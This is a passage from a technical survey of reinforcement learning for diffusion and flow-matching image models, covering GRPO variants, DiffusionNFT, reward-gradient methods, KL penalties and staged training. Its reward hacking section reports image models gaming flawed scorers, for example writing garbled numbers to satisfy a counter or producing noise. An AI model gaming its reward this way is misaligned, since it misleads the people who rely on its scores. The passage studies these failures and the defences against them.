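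Training used only 10 denoising steps per image instead of the usual 40. This made it more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward, even though the training images looked worse. Too little noise slowed learning, and too much ruined the images, so that every reward was zero and training failed.

#### DanceGRPO and cheaper variants

*DanceGRPO* (2025) appeared in the same month and applies GRPO to both diffusion and flow-matching models. According to *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025), it works for image, text-to-video and image-to-video generation, with rewards for aesthetics, fit to the prompt and motion. *DanceGRPO* reports improvements of up to 181% over its baselines. Such percentages are hard to interpret for learned scores because their zero point is arbitrary.

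Later methods add less noise. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), which cleans up speech recordings, follows the image methods MixGRPO and Flow-GRPO-Fast in adding noise only during a window of steps. It trains only on those steps and runs the others deterministically. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the sampler deterministic at every step and replaces step probabilities with a contrast based on distances between samples.

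### Training on the noising process instead

Treating denoising steps as actions ties training to one kind of sampler, as Jiang and colleagues point out in their work on DiPOD. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids step probabilities, so any sampler can make the images. The program keeps only the finished images and their rewards, then adds noise to the images as in ordinary diffusion training.

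The rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an image that is average for its prompt. Write v for the true velocity, $v_{\text{old}}$ for the prediction of the model that made the images, and κ for a number that sets the strength of the update. The loss is

$$r\,\lVert v^+ - v \rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^- - v \rVert^2,$$

$$v^+ = v_{\text{old}} + \kappa\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}), \qquad v^- = v_{\text{old}} - \kappa\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}).$$

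The loss is low if the new model has moved towards the velocity of a good image or away from that of a bad one. Suppose a noisy latent is equally likely to have come from a good image with velocity 0.6 and reward 1, or a bad one with velocity 0.2 and reward 0. The old model predicts the average, 0.4. The loss is lowest when the new model predicts 0.6 if κ = 1, or 0.8 if κ = 0.5, so a smaller κ gives a larger change.

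In direct comparisons on single rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. It reached 0.98 on GenEval in about 1,000 rounds, whereas Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 in more than 5,000. DiffusionNFT started at 0.24 because it trains without classifier-free guidance. The original model scores 0.63 with guidance, which most users would switch on, so measuring from 0.24 exaggerates the improvement.

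When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of the loss that uses the bad images, the rewards collapsed almost at once. Training was also unstable if the newest model always made the next images, so they used a slowly updated average of recent models instead. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that predict the average velocity over a longer stretch of the path, which lets them make an image in very few steps.

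### Sending the gradient back through the sampler

All the methods so far use the reward only as a number. But many scorers are neural networks, so training can also use the gradient of the score, which measures how the score would change with each pixel. Backpropagation carries this gradient through the decoder and the denoising steps to the denoiser's weights. Each image then gives a detailed direction for improving the weights.

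The reward must be differentiable, which rules out counting objects with a detector or measuring file size. Vision-language judges that write out their verdicts are also impractical, as Liu and colleagues note in their DiNa-LRM paper.

Memory is the main obstacle, because computing the gradient normally requires keeping the network's internal values from every step. At the 6 GB per step that Yang and colleagues estimated for D3PO, 50 steps would take 300 GB. The gradient can also grow or shrink as it passes back through the steps. After 50 steps, a gradient multiplied by 1.1 at each step is 117 times as large, while one multiplied by 0.9 falls to 0.5% of its original size.

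Three methods from 2023 introduced the usual shortcuts:

| Method | How it saves memory |
|---|---|
| ReFL | Samples without gradients down to a random late step, predicts the clean image from there, and sends the gradient back through that prediction only |
| DRaFT | Trains a small set of added weights and recomputes internal values instead of storing them; a cheaper version uses only the last few steps |
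| AlignProp | Also uses added weights and recomputation, and varies at random how many steps the gradient passes through |

The last denoising steps mostly settle detail, so shortcuts that use only those steps suit changes in style and sharpness better than changes in the number or position of objects. Zheng and colleagues call reward gradients highly effective, but say that memory use and exploding gradients limit them to steps with little noise.

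Another option is to leave the model unchanged and use the scorer's gradient during sampling. When Black and colleagues tried this for the prompt "wolf", the aesthetic score rose from 5.95 to 6.14, compared with 6.63 for DDPO, and each image took almost two minutes instead of four seconds.

#### Why gradients find flaws so quickly

A policy gradient can exploit a flaw in the scorer only after some sampled image happens to benefit from it, whereas the reward's gradient points towards the flaw straight away. Suppose a scorer has a meaningless sensitivity of 0.001 to each of the 16,384 numbers in a latent, positive for some and negative for others. Shifting each number up or down by 0.1 at random typically changes the score by about 0.013, while following the gradient's signs with shifts of the same size raises it by 1.64, or 128 times as much, without improving the image.

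The same efficiency helps when the score is right, so these methods learn quickly at first, but developers need to stop training early. DRaFT and AlignProp train added weights, which developers can also scale down afterwards to weaken the effect.

### Reward hacking in images

Overoptimisation, which the image literature usually calls reward hacking, is often easy to see. When Black and colleagues rewarded large image files, the model eventually produced nothing but noise. When a vision-language model checked the number of animals, the model being trained learned to write something like the number on the image, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. A subtler change came from training on animals and activities, which made nearly all the images more like cartoons, possibly because the vision-language model recognises simple drawings more easily, or because such scenes are usually drawings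 in the original training data.

A simple test is to score images with measures that played no part in training, on ordinary prompts. The Flow-GRPO team did this with several measures, including DeQA, an automatic rating of image quality:

| Reward used in training | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
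| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text in images | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text in images | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Training on GenEval without the penalty badly damaged image quality, but the GenEval score did not reflect this. When trained on PickScore without the penalty, the model settled on a single style and made nearly identical images from different starting noise. The PickScore rows don't show this failure because measures that score one image at a time can't detect it. Detecting it requires generating several images per prompt and comparing them with each other, for example by the average distance between their CLIP vectors.

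#### KL penalties and early stopping

For language models, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had no advantage over stopping earlier. Black and colleagues cited this result when they left the penalty out and picked the last good checkpoint by eye. Liu and colleagues disagree for flow matching, where their models trained with a suitable penalty reached the same reward as those trained without one and kept their quality and variety, but took longer to train.

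The final scores in the table can't settle the question, because an unpenalised run may have passed through a better checkpoint earlier. They do show that a model can reach a high task score without losing quality. The penalty doesn't fully prevent reward hacking, which Liu and colleagues still saw occasionally on certain prompts. In practice it makes sense to use the penalty and also to choose the checkpoint by measures that the training did not optimise.

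#### Mixed rewards

Training on several rewards makes it harder to raise one at the expense of the others. Zheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five rewards, starting with three learned scorers and then adding GenEval and text accuracy. They compared it with Flow-GRPO models trained on one reward each:

| Training | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
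| None, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 5.36 |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 5.32 |
| Flow-GRPO on text | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 5.32 |
| Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 5.90 |
| DiffusionNFT on five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 6.01 |

The model trained only on PickScore got worse at GenEval, while the one trained on five rewards nearly matched or beat each specialist. Its aesthetic score also rose, although that wasn't one of the five rewards. This is encouraging, but learned scorers often favour similar images, so the five rewards aren't independent checks, and none of these scores measures how varied the images are.

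Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026), in *MIRO*, found a sharper conflict using a different method. They give the model each training image's scores as an extra input during pre-training, and ask for high scores when generating. A model that received only the aesthetic score got 33 on GenEval, compared with 52 for a model with no scores and 57 for one with all seven. Users can also change the balance between scores after training, whereas reinforcement learning fixes it during training. In a version trained partly on synthetic captions, asking for a lower aesthetic score raised GenEval from 68 to 75 and lowered the measured aesthetic score from 6.28 to 5.24.

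### The order of training and the choice of method

Dufour and colleagues describe the standard sequence for image models as pre-training on web data, fine-tuning on a selected subset, and then preference training. Some models split preference training into several stages. Qwen-Image, a 2025 model from Alibaba, went through supervised fine-tuning, then large-scale DPO, then a smaller amount of GRPO. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, from the same year, went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO, a variant of GRPO and a method based on reward gradients. ByteDance's video model Seedance 1.0 skipped DPO and, after supervised fine-tuning, was trained to maximise the scores of several reward models directly.

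Developers also still use DPO without a reinforcement learning stage, as in Stable Diffusion 3 and the 2026 model ERNIE-Image. Some developers then compress the model so that it needs fewer sampling steps. For example, SD3-Turbo's developers started this compression from models already tuned with DPO, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues.

It makes sense to run reinforcement learning after fine-tuning and DPO, because it takes the most computation per update and learns only from images the model already makes. A model that never draws a dolphin on a bike gets no reward for one, but fine-tuning and DPO can first make such successes more common. Each stage also tends to reduce the variety of the images, so it is worth measuring variety after every stage.

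| Situation | Method to try first | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| A small set of excellent images | Supervised fine-tuning | Whether the model copies their faults or loses variety |
| Many stored preference pairs | Diffusion-DPO | Whether denoising errors rise on preferred images |
| People or a judge can compare new images, but their scores are unreliable | DPO on pairs from the current model | Whether quality still improves in later rounds |
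| A program can check the result, such as a count or a word | DiffusionNFT or Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | Image quality on unrelated prompts |
| A differentiable scorer, and a goal of better style or detail | ReFL or DRaFT, with early stopping | Human comparisons of successive checkpoints |
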